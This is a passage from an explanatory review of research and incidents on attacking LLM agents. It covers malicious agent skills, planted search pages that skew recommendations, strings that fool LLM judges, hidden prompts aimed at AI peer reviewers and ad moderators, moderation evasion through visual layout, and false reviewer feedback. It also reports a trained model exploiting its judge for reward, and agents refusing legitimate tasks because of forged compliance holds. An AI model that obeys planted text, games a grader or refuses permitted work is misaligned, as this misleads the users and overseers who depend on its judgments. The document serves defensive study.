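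Most of these skills did their damage during setup, so the agent did not have to choose them over rival tools. Three of the other six were closer to the laboratory attacks. Two were working search tools for a prediction market, with a hidden back door that opened whenever someone ran a search. The third posed as a weather tool and sent the file containing the agent's credentials to an outside address. Koi describes no skill with a listing optimised to beat its rivals. The experiments show that such listings can work, but these attackers published hundreds of malicious skills using ordinary deception.

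By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, a later analysis by another security company, counts at least 1,184. Neither figure measures how many people installed the skills. Qu and colleagues also cite an audit of 42,447 skills that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so that percentage doesn't measure attacks.

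ClawHub responded by scanning skills with a tool called ClawScan and with VirusTotal, which combines many malware scanners. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, studied the directory between February and May 2026 and still found five malicious skills available for download. One had evaded the scanners because 22 megabytes of padding made the file too large for many of them to process.

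Two of the five made money without stealing passwords. One presented itself as an adviser on banks and brokers. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products before answering any financial question and always to use the publisher's affiliate links, which the publisher could change after installation. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. Malware scanners are poorly suited to finding such skills because much of the harmful behaviour is in plain-language instructions that the agent carries out with its normal permissions. ClawHub removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

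## Can an attacker skew what an agent buys, recommends or grades?

An attacker can skew what an agent buys, recommends or grades without giving it an order, because the agent has to base these decisions on text written by strangers. As Qu and colleagues point out, a biased review involves no unauthorised tool call, so a defence that checks only the agent's tool calls won't block it.

### Recommendations

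Chen, Ren and colleagues (*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, 2026) measured how often planted web pages get a search agent to recommend an attacker's product or service. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a brand for the attacker to promote for each question. The agent's first search returned a saved list of up to ten Google results, and the researchers had replaced the first result, or the first three, with fake ones.

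They tested five kinds of attack. The first hid text where page-reading software would find it but a human visitor would not. One version of this text ordered the agent to recommend the brand, and another presented the recommendation as a third party's evidence. The second attack put the claim only in the snippet, the short summary under a search result, and not on the page itself. The other three relied on sources that looked trustworthy. Fake authority used a single page that seemed to come from an institution, false consensus used three pages of different kinds that agreed with each other, and citation chain used an authoritative page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both. The table shows how many of the 44 questions each attack succeeded on, with the overall success rate in the last column.

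| Model | Hidden command | Hidden claim | Snippet | Fake authority | False consensus | Citation chain | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 32 | 29 | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 20 | 33 | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 22 | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 27 | 20.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 17.4% |
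| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 13 | 18 | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

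The hidden commands almost never worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, the command succeeded for one of 44 questions, while a claim hidden in the same places succeeded for eight of the 44. Chen and colleagues say this is because safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse planted instructions, and false evidence contains no such instructions. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers did not examine how any of the models were trained.

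Gemini 3 Flash also treated agreement between sources as strong evidence without checking whether the sources were independent. In a follow-up test of false consensus, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one fake page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Neither repeating the same page nor its rank in the results made much difference.

The two most resistant models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, about 1.4 times per question, and probably relied more on what it had learned in training. That would help with established products but much less with new ones.

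A smaller experiment on agent add-ons is consistent with this. In each of ten scenarios, three fake sources recommended an invented skill for OpenClaw, the agent framework that the ClawHavoc campaign targeted. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the skill and gave the install command in all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but when the search results were genuine, it also failed to give a useful answer in any of the ten scenarios, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. The newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 invented skills in a test across three ecosystems.

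The success rates don't count attacks that only partly shifted the answer. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15% of the failed citation-chain attacks, the answer still moved by at least 0.3 from the agent's answer to clean results. But the experiment assumes the attacker has already got the fake pages into the search results, which may be difficult. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fake pages and judged the answers, including its own, though its verdicts matched those of Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample.

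The software around the model can make an attack more or less effective. Running the agents in OpenClaw's default setup lowered the overall success rate of attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7, but it raised the success rate of fake authority on Gemini 3 Flash by 31.8 percentage points. The researchers did not identify which part of the setup caused these changes.

### Purchases

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure what sways a shopping agent. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a typical customer. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags to separate the effect of each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now outdated.

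All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. If Claude picked a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick it about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The effect persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position did not substantially reduce it.

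The next table shows how a tag or a slightly better rating changes a product's 10% chance of being picked.

| Model | "Sponsored" tag | "Overall Pick" tag | Rating 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 16.0% |

The models were slightly less likely to pick a product tagged as sponsored and much more likely to pick one tagged as endorsed by the shop. Sponsorship can still make a product more likely to be picked overall, because advertisers usually pay for a better position as well as the tag.

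Sellers write their own product descriptions, though the shop controls positions and tags. Allouah and colleagues gave another model one seller's description and the sales shares of all the products, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. After a single rewrite, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. As with tool listings, some of the gain may come from clearer writing rather than an attack.

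How often a sales message wins is a poor measure of its strength, because several messages can win nearly every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured strength in money instead. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They call the increase the price-equivalent of the sentence:

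PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

Here g is the price increase as a share of the original price, and S(g) is how often the model picks the product at the increased price. The infimum (inf) is the smallest increase that brings S(g) down to one half. Across 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, the model picked the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices in six of the tested conditions, yet the price-equivalents for those six ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, that is an increase of $1.60 in the weakest condition and $21.40 in the strongest.

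One of the largest premiums came when one product was described as kept by nine out of ten buyers and the other as returned by one in ten. The two statements give the same information, so a careful buyer should not pay more for the first product.

Page design can have a similar effect. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), preselecting a product raised the share of agents choosing it from about 50% to 92%, or to 86% when the agents reasoned at length first. Results like these come from test shops and questions written by researchers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI product recommendations works this way and doesn't test the products consumers use.

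### Grading

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. This judge evaluates an answer against set criteria and returns a score or a yes or no. It can also compare two answers or rank several. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works and selected 45 for *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the security of these judges. They found that earlier surveys had mentioned attacks on judges only briefly, if at all.

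JudgeDeceiver, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of an attack that optimises text to fool an LLM judge. The attacker adds the text to one of the candidate answers so that the judge selects that answer. Text optimised this way tends to look unnatural.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for strings that a model might plausibly write by itself. Their judges see a question, a reference answer and a response, and must say whether the response is correct. The verdict depends on the difference between two scores:

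F = z_No − z_Yes

The judge scores each possible next word and answers "Yes" if that word scores higher than "No", and "No" if it scores lower. The search starts with the judge's own predictions of how a solution might begin and extends the most likely ones up to seven tokens. It keeps those that make the judge answer "Yes" when they replace a response. The attacker doesn't need to give the judge a command.

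In 22 of 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four datasets, this fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions where it had correctly rejected the original response. A question counted if any string in a large pool worked, and one pool held 936 strings. The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%. The strings replaced the whole response, so the judge was approving an answer with no solution in it. When the researchers instead added the strings to the end of an incorrect solution, the average success rate was 58.1% on a specialised judge called Omni-Judge, 27.5% on Llama 3.2 3B, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero on two other specialised judges.

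Li, Wu and Liu worry mainly about training, where a judge can be fooled without an outside attacker. If the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, the model being trained can learn to produce strings that the judge wrongly approves. This happened in eight of 20 runs when they trained a model on maths problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. After they trained the judge to reject such strings, it happened in none of 20.

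### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* revealed that papers by researchers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained instructions to AI reviewers, hidden from human readers by white text or tiny fonts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review to follow, with major strengths and only trivial weaknesses. There may have been many more, because authors could hide a prompt in a conference submission and remove it before publishing the paper.

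These prompts are commands, so they attack instruction integrity as well as the grade. It is unclear how well they worked. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested one on two rejected papers, using five GPT-4o reviews of each paper with the prompt and five without. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. GPT-4o had already scored both papers highly, which left little room for improvement. Collu and colleagues' own prompts, which imitated the formatting of a model's input, generally succeeded. In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), which Lin cites, injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

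Some of the authors said they were setting a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this excuse because a trap needs only a harmless instruction that leaves a recognisable trace in the review, but these instructions all favoured the author.

The organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 have since hidden prompts in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used language models, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that they rejected 497 papers connected to 398 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models and then did. This is good evidence that hidden instructions still worked on the tools reviewers were using, though a model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than an instruction to praise a paper.

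Another conference, ICLR 2026, classed hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). Such a rule doesn't cover an author who only changes how the paper is written, and *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that changing the writing can be enough to game an AI review.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Judgment integrity requires an agent to ignore anything that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. Critics could say this property is too vague to test, because some decisions lack the agreed correct answer that a maths problem has. For example, there is no agreed answer to which toothpaste to buy, and two competent reviewers can disagree about how much clear writing should count.

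Qu and colleagues admit that the concept is hard to formalise, but argue that naming it at least exposes a gap in existing defences. That is a good reason to study the problem, but testers still need a way to decide which changes should count. Some cases are easy. The order of a list is irrelevant when it carries no information, and so is the choice between "nine in ten keep it" and "one in ten returns it". A model whose decision changes in these cases has a problem, whatever people think about harder ones.

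Users can settle some of the harder cases by stating their preferences. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) told shopping agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, and the effect of sales messages almost disappeared. Such an instruction changes the query q in the formula, which changes what counts as irrelevant. But few users will think of every such preference in advance, and the agents applied the stated ones so rigidly that they largely ignored other considerations.

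Reputation is harder to classify. Qu and colleagues treat a paper's claim of expert praise as irrelevant. Buecheler and colleagues are more cautious and say endorsements can carry information, so an agent that responds to one is not necessarily irrational.

Both can be right, because an endorsement differs from a seller's claim to have one. Suppose a respected reviewer praises 60% of good products and 10% of bad ones. Real praise from that reviewer then multiplies by six the odds that a product is good. If any seller can add a sentence claiming the praise, sellers of bad products will add it as often as sellers of good ones, and the buyer learns nothing from it. Likewise, in Chen and colleagues' false consensus, three pages by one attacker should count no more than one.

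Relevance therefore depends partly on who wrote the text and whether the agent can check it. The formula does not represent these factors separately, since d combines all the untrusted data. To apply the formula to reputation, the agent would need reliable information about where each claim came from.

Qu and colleagues accept that no current system satisfies the formula for every irrelevant addition, which could make it seem too demanding. They compare it to formal verification, where a standard of correctness is useful even for programs too large to prove correct. Developers can still measure how far a system falls short. For example, a sales message worth 1.6% of the price is a much smaller failure than one worth 21.4%, although both violate the formula.

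### Are people any steadier?

People are also swayed by bestseller labels and expert praise, so an agent could fail to meet the formula and still be a better buyer than its user. Cherep and colleagues compared 17 models with 30 people, who each made 50 choices between pairs of products. A sales message or special offer made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. With the same pairs, the effect was smaller for nine of the models and larger for eight, reaching 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

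The researchers nevertheless conclude that agents are more easily influenced than people on every measure. They rely partly on trials in which the two products had equal ratings and prices. The effect reached 62.1 points for GPT-4o in those trials, but the human participants did not take part in them. The researchers also count sensitivity to price and ratings as a bias, though a sensible buyer should usually care about both. The results suggest that some of these models, all of which are now old, were much easier to sway than people, and others were not.

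In peer review, instructions hidden in white text work only on LLM reviewers, but self-praise and polished writing could sway human reviewers too. The experiments on hidden prompts do not measure how much these influence people.

Agents might be easier to exploit than people, even if both were equally easy to sway on average. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that this is because agents consistently show the same biases, whereas people's biases vary. A seller who finds a description that works on one copy of a model can expect it to work on the others. This advantage may not last, since Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top.

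## How can an attacker corrupt a moderation decision or force a refusal?

A model that moderates content does much the same job as one that grades answers, but its verdict decides what other people see. An attacker may want it to approve a forbidden post or remove a harmless one. Other agents must judge whether a task is safe before they act, and an attacker can make them refuse legitimate work by planting false signs of risk.

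### How platforms use models to moderate

Large platforms usually moderate in stages:

1. A user submits a post, and an automated moderator classifies it as safe or unsafe.
2. If the moderator has low confidence or the case is ambiguous, the software passes the post to a human reviewer.
3. The platform publishes the post, labels it or removes it.
4. If the author appeals, someone reviews the decision again.

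*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated moderator as an imperfect filter with human reviewers behind it. But an attacker who gets a confident "safe" from the model also avoids human review, at least until another user reports the post.

Language models now do much of the content moderation on some large platforms. Meta said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) gives a reported target of more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. People at Meta still handle some decisions, such as account appeals, according to eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in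 favour of AI* (2026) describes a similar change at TikTok.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and find 10% more violations. It also reports that some Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove legitimate posts. Both accounts can be true, because the average can improve while some groups of users get worse decisions.

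Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, then gave several models the posts and Bluesky's rules. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 27 broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. GPT-5.6 found about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. Bluesky's own system, which combines software with human moderators, flagged no harmless posts but found only about three of the 27.

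With only 27 violations in the sample, these figures are rough. The models did better on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where they found 96% to 98% of the violations, and they flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified organisations. Detailed rules helped a lot, since models given only short definitions of each kind of harm flagged about twice as many random posts. So without any attack, current models are useful moderators but miss about a third of the violations in ordinary traffic.

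### Whitewashing and smearing

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways a moderation decision can go wrong. Whitewashing gets a moderator to approve content that breaks the rules, and smearing gets it to flag acceptable content as a violation.

Whoever posted the content usually gains from whitewashing. A fraudster wants an advertisement approved, and someone running a harassment campaign wants the abuse to stay online. Smearing helps people who want to silence someone else, such as a business that wants a rival's advertisements removed or an activist who wants an opponent's account suspended.

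The two attacks also need different access. Whitewashing needs no special access, because authors write their own posts. An attacker who wants to smear someone else's post normally can't edit it, so they have to influence the decision through something else the moderator reads, such as a complaint or a reviewer's comment.

### Text that people see and models miss

Most attempts to get forbidden text past a filter alter the words, for example with misspellings or synonyms. Yang and colleagues instead placed short, unaltered toxic phrases inside harmless customer reviews, and used spacing, emphasis and position to make the phrases stand out to a person.

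They began with 108 layouts and tested them on people first. In one round, 120 participants compared pairs of texts and said which made the harmful phrase easier to recognise. The researchers kept the best 21 layouts. In the next round, 250 other participants read one text at a time and typed out any harmful words they saw. For ten layouts, at least 80% of participants recognised the phrase.

After that, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about how the moderation system works. They submit the text in one layout and, if the system rejects it, try another. Yang and colleagues ran this attack on 13 systems, including commercial moderation services, general-purpose models and open models built for safety screening. When the attacker had up to three attempts per text, the systems detected fewer than 1% of the disguised phrases, while more than 86% of human readers recognised them.

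The table shows how often six of the systems detected hate speech when the attacker had only one attempt. About 92% of readers recognised the harmful phrase in the layout used here.

| System | Plain text | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Perspective API | 77.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 95.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 4.4% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 86.8% | 11.8% |
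| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 11.8% |

The highest detection rate for disguised text in any category was 16.7%, for Azure on sexual content. Three older attacks that changed the words worked much less well, getting past GPT-4o in at most 10% of cases.

The gap arises because a text model receives a sequence of tokens rather than the page a person sees. Colour and other formatting may disappear before the text reaches the model, or arrive as symbols that carry little meaning for it. A reader groups the emphasised words into one message, but in the sequence those words can be far apart, with praise for a hotel in between. When harmless words made up 90% of a text, its embedding (the numbers that represent its meaning) lay among those of harmless posts.

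Dilution seems to account for much of the attack's success. Mixing the toxic phrase into a harmless review was enough to evade Perspective API about 70% of the time, and adding the visual cues raised this to 99%. The attack is therefore largely a failure of judgment integrity, in which the praise for the hotel is the irrelevant addition.

The recognition rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the participants knew they were looking for harmful language. But they were not simply guessing, since other participants who were given the same instructions and only harmless texts reported harm about 3% of the time. A person scrolling quickly might miss a phrase that the first group found, but the target of a threat might look more closely.

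The tested models are also old, and the "under 1%" result does not hold for every kind of filter. Yang and colleagues separately tested four small toxicity classifiers, which still caught 12% to 16% of the disguised texts after three attempts.

Adjusting the score at which a system flags a text gave little protection and made the system less accurate on other posts. Removing formatting before the model reads the text doesn't solve the problem, because some of the visual cues are ordinary characters. Yang and colleagues think developers need to build knowledge of such layouts into the model, and that a warning in the prompt or a few examples won't be enough. A platform could also show a model an image of the post as it appears on screen. The models in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark accept images, but the benchmark did not test disguised text.

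Guard models, which are trained to screen other models' inputs and outputs, can also be misled by the text they judge.

### Hidden instructions to advertisement reviewers

A fraudster can also plant instructions for the AI moderator, as attackers do to hijack other agents. In March 2026 Unit 42 described a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, along with a claim that a compliance team had already checked it.

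The page contained 24 versions of this instruction. Some were invisible to a human visitor because of their size, colour or position, others were encoded or translated, and some appeared only after the page had loaded. The author had numbered the methods in the code. With so many versions, the attack might still work even if a security tool removes most of them.

Unit 42 had first reported the page in December 2025 and knew of no earlier case of a malicious page aimed at an AI advertisement reviewer. It also knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use. The page is therefore good evidence that fraudsters are trying this attack, but no evidence of how often it works. Across all the pages with planted instructions that Unit 42 found, 9.5% of the attempts were meant to get past AI moderation. (A chart in the same report gives 5.5%.)

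The incentive is growing because Meta is moving most of its ad review to language models, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said AI is well suited to areas such as scams, where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics". Software can adapt faster than a large workforce of contractors, but a contractor would not have read or obeyed the hidden text on the page for military glasses.

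### False feedback from a reviewer

Some platforms have a model give a first verdict, let a human reviewer comment on it, and then have the model decide again. In August 2026 Lu and colleagues published a test of what happens when the reviewer's comment is false. They used posts that people had already labelled as hateful or normal, and put each model through three steps:

1. The model reads a post and a definition of hate speech, and answers "hateful" or "normal".
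2. The researchers show it the post again, with its own answer and a comment attributed to a trained human annotator. The comment argues for the wrong label.
3. The model answers again.

The post and the definition stay the same, so a careful moderator would have little reason to change a correct answer. The researchers wrote four kinds of comment, and the table shows how these affected GPT-5.1 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts.

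| Reviewer's comment | GPT-5.1's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No comment | 83.88% |
| States the wrong label with almost no argument | 80.54% |
| Proposes a stricter or looser rule for what counts as hateful | 72.21% |
| Gives a misleading explanation of this particular post | 71.25% |
| Combines the rule and the explanation | 63.37% |

GPT-5.1 mostly kept its answer when the reviewer merely disagreed, but changed it much more often when the reviewer gave an argument. The new rule and the misleading explanation also worked on partly different posts. Explanations tended to work on short or ambiguous posts, where they supplied a meaning, while rules worked on posts that clearly mentioned a group but might or might not count as hateful.

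The drop from 83.88% to 63.37% combines two kinds of error. Suppose GPT-5.1 moderates 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 normal ones. Without false feedback, it passes 223 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 99 of the normal ones as hateful. With the combined comment, it passes 439 hateful posts and flags 294 normal ones. The attacker therefore gets about 215 more hateful posts passed and about 195 more normal posts flagged.

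The next table gives the same counts for six models, before and after the combined comment.

| Model | Hateful posts passed, per 1,000 | Normal posts condemned, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 223 → 439 | 99 → 294 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 107 → 358 | 198 → 611 |
| Claude 4.5 | 175 → 659 | 113 → 588 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 350 → 402 | 85 → 697 |
| Qwen3-8B | 148 → 619 | 334 → 936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 249 → 992 | 291 → 925 |

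Accuracy without an attack did not reliably predict resistance to one. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 were both slightly more accurate than GPT-5.1 before the false feedback and much less accurate after it. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the largest was the most accurate at first and the least accurate after the false feedback. The smallest looked more robust only because it labeled most posts hateful regardless of their content.

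All six models are older or smaller than the current flagships, and they had to answer with a single word, which gave them no room to examine the reviewer's argument. A dishonest human reviewer who can overrule the model doesn't need to persuade it. The attack is more useful where the model makes the final decision, or where an outsider can write something that the software presents as a reviewer's comment.

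### Why smearing was usually easier

Most of the models were misled more often on normal posts than on hateful ones. The difference was larger on a second collection, the Implicit Hate Corpus, which has many indirectly hostile posts. There the combined comment cut accuracy across four models by an average of 69.7% of its original value on normal posts and 23.1% on hateful posts.

After the attacks, different models agreed with each other more on hateful posts than on normal ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because hateful posts often contain clearer signs of hostility, while smearing relies on weak or ambiguous cues. That difference could also make smearing easier. Clear hostility is still in a post after a reviewer has explained it away as a joke, but normal posts contain no comparable sign of innocence, so someone can propose a hidden meaning for almost any sentence about a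 group of people.

The definition in the prompt may also contribute, because it counts both explicit and implicit hostility as hateful. A reviewer can therefore allege coded prejudice, even unfairly, and still be applying the definition, but has to contradict it to insist that only direct attacks count.

A general tendency to answer "hateful" explains less of this pattern. Qwen3-8B had that tendency before the attack, but Gemma 4 had the opposite tendency and was still very easy to push towards smearing. Some models did not follow the pattern. Llama 3.1 8B was easier to push towards whitewashing, while the easier direction for Claude 4.5 depended on the kind of comment. GPT-5.1 was slightly easier to push towards whitewashing on the first collection and easier to push towards smearing on the second. Because the easier direction varies, a platform would have to test its own model in both.

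### Defending the second verdict

A platform that had its model ignore reviewers would lose their corrections. In tests by Lu and colleagues, honest comments of the combined kind raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.87% to 97.25%, while false comments lowered it to 22.25%. The model's decisions mostly followed the last comment it received, which helps if the reviewer is right.

The researchers first tried adding a second opinion by putting an honest reviewer's comment, with its own rule and explanation, ahead of the false one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy recovered from 22.25% to 53.71%, but a model that called every post hateful would score 50% on this test. Qwen3-8B now judged 99.8% of hateful posts correctly and only 7.6% of normal ones. When the two comments disagreed, it mostly called the post hateful, so the second opinion stopped whitewashing but did almost nothing to prevent smearing.

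Next they told the model, after its second verdict, to set the reviewer's opinion aside and judge the post afresh. This raised Qwen3-8B to 44.28%, but Gemma 4 rose only from 47.30% to 49.59%. Most of the recovery was on normal posts. The false comment was still in the prompt while the model reconsidered, which may be why the instruction helped so little. A neutral request to reconsider did worse, lowering GPT-5.1's accuracy by a further 9% to 14%.

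Extra training worked far better. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of this kind of second verdict. Qwen3-8B then scored 87.59% without false feedback and 84.57% with it. Before the training, the attack reduced accuracy by an average of 92.5% on normal posts and 59.7% on hateful posts across the three models and both collections. After it, the reductions were 4.3% and 0.6%.

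These results are impressive for comments like those in the training examples. An attacker who knew about the training could try a different kind of argument, which would be a harder test. The reported scores also don't show whether the trained models still accept honest corrections, since a model that never revised its decisions would resist false feedback perfectly.

### Agents that stop when they should act

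An attacker can also exploit an agent's caution to make it refuse. Unit 42 found web pages designed to make AI assistants refuse to process them, sometimes by setting off a safety filter. The owner of such a page may only want to keep AI tools away. Inside a company, the same method could delay a payment or stop a report from reaching a customer.

Agents have difficulty stopping when they should, even without an attacker. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change that gives the agent a good reason not to proceed. In one pair, for example, the agent is told to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document. In the first task, all the records list 2024 as the approved version, but in the second, the company's registry lists 2025.

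A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, such as sending an email, and a language model judges whether its final reply accepts or declines the task. The agent scores only if it acts in one task and abstains in the other. An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. If an agent acted at random with probability p, it would get a pair right with probability

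p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, so random behaviour gets at most 25% of the pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem too late, for instance cancelling a flight before finding that they couldn't book the replacement.

In November 2026, Xiao's *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* used these tasks to test forced refusal. The attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in a document the agent will read, and can't change the company's official records. Xiao took the task that the agent should complete and added a false notice of an urgent compliance hold, which forbade any action on the item.

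Xiao used 63 of the 263 pairs for the attack, choosing those in which the reason to stop appears only while the agent is working, either as conflicting evidence or as a newly discovered risk. In 12 of these, the software discarded the added text before the agent could read it, which left 51 pairs in about 21 environments. Xiao counted a forced refusal when an agent completed the ordinary task but failed the same task with the notice added.

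Each model ran once with its original prompt and once with an added instruction to put caution first.

| Model | Forced refusals, original prompt | Forced refusals, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 51 (9.8%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 of 51 (21.6%) | 33 of 51 (64.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 of 51 (27.5%) | 21 of 51 (41.2%) |

The cautious prompt made the attack more effective on every model. Gemini went from the most resistant to the least. It completed 96% of the ordinary tasks under both prompts, so an operator who tested it without an attacker would have seen no drop in performance from the extra caution. GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret because the cautious prompt also lowered its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 88% to 71%.

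The false notice was a poor forgery, labelled as coming from an unauthenticated outside inbox and as unchecked against company records. In one run, DeepSeek identified the document's official status as "approved", with no restrictions, but still treated the notice as authoritative.

However, the cautious prompt had told the agents to stop and report if they found any warning, hold or restriction, so an agent that stopped was following its operator's instructions. Much of the increase therefore shows the danger of that instruction, which lets anyone who can write "hold" in a document halt the work. The refusals under the original prompt are better evidence of a weakness in the models themselves.

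### Checking a warning before obeying it

Ignoring warnings would protect an agent from this attack but make it dangerous in other ways, so Xiao proposes that the agent look for confirmation before it stops. Each record carries a label showing how far to trust its source. If a warning comes only from an untrusted source, the agent checks the official records and the content itself. It stops if either confirms the risk and otherwise continues.

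The table shows how often agents completed tasks that contained a false warning. There were 15 tasks about analysing documents and 16 about writing and publishing them.

| Model and tasks | Original prompt | Cautious prompt | Checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, analysis | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, analysis | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, analysis | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishing | 69% | 19% | 75% |
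| GPT-5.4, publishing | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, publishing | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Telling agents to check first always worked better than a blanket instruction to be cautious. It improved only slightly on the original prompt, and in two of the six rows the agents completed fewer tasks than with that prompt. Differences of a few percentage points mean little because there were so few tasks, mostly run once each. The strongest practical lesson is to avoid the blanket instruction.

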